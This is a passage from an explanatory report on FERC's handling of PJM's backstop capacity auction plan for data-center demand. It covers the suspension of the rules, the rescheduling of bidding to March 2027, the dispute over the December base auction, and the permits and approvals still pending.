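FERC normally has 60 days to act. If it does nothing, the new rules take effect. It can accept a filing, reject it, or accept it and suspend it while it looks into particular problems. FERC staff can also send a deficiency letter asking for more information, and the 60 days usually start again when the applicant answers. But under section 205, FERC cannot redesign the proposal. In *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC*, a 2017 case about PJM's capacity market, a federal appeals court held that FERC may make only minor changes,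 and only if the applicant agrees.

A suspension can last at most five months, during which the rules do not apply even though FERC has accepted them. The rules then take effect whether or not FERC has finished its review, and FERC can order refunds later if it finds that customers paid too much. This works well for an ordinary rate increase, because a utility can return the money, but less well for a one-time purchase. Once PJM has signed 15-year contracts and developers have borrowed against them, PJM would have to charge other customers to fund a refund.

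Section 206 of the same law covers challenges to existing rules. Customers, companies and states can file a complaint, and FERC can open a case itself. Whoever brings the case must prove that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before FERC can write a replacement. FERC has no fixed deadline for a final decision.

A complaint from November 2024 illustrates both steps. The Joint Consumer Advocates (2024), a group of offices from four states and the District of Columbia, argued that PJM's capacity auction was producing unreasonable prices despite adequate supply, and asked FERC to set new ones. The standard is hard to meet. Troutman Energy Report explains that Oklo, the nuclear developer that PJM removed from its connection queue, lost its section 206 case because it did not prove that PJM had broken its own rules.

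### How PJM lost the September date

The sixtieth day after July 31 was September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, so PJM's schedule worked only if FERC accepted everything. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for the full five months because of the cost terms. It also opened a section 206 case so that it could order changes if its review found them necessary.

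PJM could not take bids under rules that were not in effect, and it canceled the bidding window of September 30 to October 21. Howland reported that Swett criticized the "mess" at PJM.

Her frustration is understandable, but FERC was partly responsible for the delay. It had pressed PJM to hold the auction in September and then suspended the rules that PJM needed to hold it. PJM's mistake was to leave no time for corrections, especially on an issue that Mills had described in May as a possible barrier. Even if PJM had filed in early June, the auction would probably have missed September. FERC would have ruled in early August, and if PJM had taken a month to amend the plan, as it did in October, a second 60-day review would have lasted until early November, still early enough to hold the auction in 2026.

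PJM wrote new terms, reviewed them with its members on October 22 and filed them under section 205 a week later, rather than argue its case in the paper hearing and wait out the suspension.

Under the new dates that PJM Inside Lines announced in October, utilities must report their new large loads before bidding opens on March 1, 2027. Bidding closes on March 28. PJM sets the final target and determines the amount of supply on April 28, then publishes the results on May 10.

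The starting date was probably chosen deliberately. A five-month suspension counted from September 30 ends around March 1, so bidding cannot start much earlier under the rules FERC has already accepted. PJM has also given FERC time to consider the new rules.

After all these changes, bidding will open in the same month that PJM proposed in April. The May acceleration still led PJM to define the target more narrowly and get FERC's approval for most of the auction rules.

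### FERC's decision on the amended plan

FERC does not appear to have ruled on the amended plan by early December 2026. Troutman Energy Report listed several FERC decisions from November 19 but none on the backstop. The usual 60-day period for a ruling ends on December 28.

If FERC accepts the plan by then, utilities will have about two months to report their large loads, and developers the same time to prepare bids. A deficiency letter could easily use up that time. For example, if FERC staff sent questions on December 21 and PJM answered two weeks later, a new 60-day review period would end on March 5, four days after bidding is supposed to start.

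A rejection would not necessarily end the purchase. The July rules could still take effect when the suspension ends, unless PJM withdrew them or FERC ordered otherwise. PJM could then legally hold the auction, but on terms that FERC had questioned and might later change. Load-serving entities would not know what they would owe, and PJM would have good reason to postpone again.

### The December base auction

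PJM had wanted to finish the backstop before its next base capacity auction, which covers 2029/2030 and was scheduled for December 2026. The delay put the backstop after that auction, and consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor wanted PJM to postpone the base auction too.

The first request came on August 28, when the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). The office pointed out that PJM was introducing stricter vetting of large loads for its 2027 forecast, which it usually completes in February, and that local approvals for data centers were becoming harder to get. A December auction would take place before that forecast was final.

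FERC's October 9 ruling made the issue more urgent, because PJM's plan to exclude new data centers without their own supply had been part of its curtailment proposal. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay the base capacity auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that holding the auction in December would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

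A figure in the billions is plausible, because a price difference of just $20 per MW-day on the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July is worth about $1 billion a year. But another delay would make the auction price less useful to developers deciding whether to build. A December auction would already be six months later than PJM's normal three-year schedule calls for. Rosner wrote in April that PJM had been in "a constant state of triage" for years, running auctions back to back to return to its normal schedule.

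Holding the base auction first could also keep projects out of the backstop, because under the July terms a project that has already sold capacity for a future year cannot bid for a backstop contract. Unless PJM changes this rule, a developer with a plant due in 2029 must choose between selling one year of capacity in December and keeping the plant eligible for a contract of up to 14 years in March. Some developers will probably wait for the longer contract, which would make the December shortfall look larger. If they win, they could sell their 2029/2030 capacity in the smaller follow-up auctions that PJM holds closer to each delivery year.

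The base auction was still scheduled for December when Howland reported the request on November 19, and neither PJM nor FERC appears to have announced a postponement since. PJM could not change the date alone. The American Public Power Association reported that when PJM sought to delay an auction in 2024, it had to consult its members and file new dates at FERC, and it kept preparing for the original date in case FERC refused. By November 19 it was too late to give the usual 60 days' notice, so FERC would have had to shorten or waive the notice period.

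### The approvals still to come

FERC's decision on the amended plan is the only approval PJM needs to open bidding. Opponents who took part in the case can ask FERC to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court. On November 19, FERC issued Order No. 920, which clarifies what happens if FERC does not answer such a request within 30 days. A request or lawsuit would not automatically stop the auction, but banks may hesitate to lend against a contract that a court could still overturn.

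State commissions have to approve the retail rates through which utilities charge data centers, but not the purchase itself. The deadline for approving the rates is later than March. The first backstop charges begin with the 2028/2029 delivery year, so states have almost 13 months after the results to finish their rules. The slowest utilities said in spring 2026 that they needed more than a year, which is feasible if they have already begun. Waiting until 2028 would still be risky, because a data center company that signs its service agreement before the rules exist may dispute a charge added afterward.

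Developers then need agreements to connect their plants, and winners must go through PJM's grid studies like any other project. The rules for those studies are still changing. On April 16, FERC approved only part of PJM's latest revisions and told PJM to explain in its tariff how developers in the same study group would share certain upgrade costs. Commissioner Judy Chang said clearer rules would reduce disputes, Utility Dive reported.

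Permits could take longer than any of these steps, and neither PJM nor FERC can issue most of them. State and local authorities decide whether a company can build a power plant on a particular site. A nuclear plant also needs a license from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a gas plant may depend on a new interstate pipeline that FERC must approve separately. In his April concurrence, Rosner cited an executive order in Delaware and a new law in Ohio as signs that states were starting to change their permitting rules. PJM will accept bids from developers who have only a credible plan for getting their permits, so some of the winners it announces in May 2027 may not yet be allowed to build.
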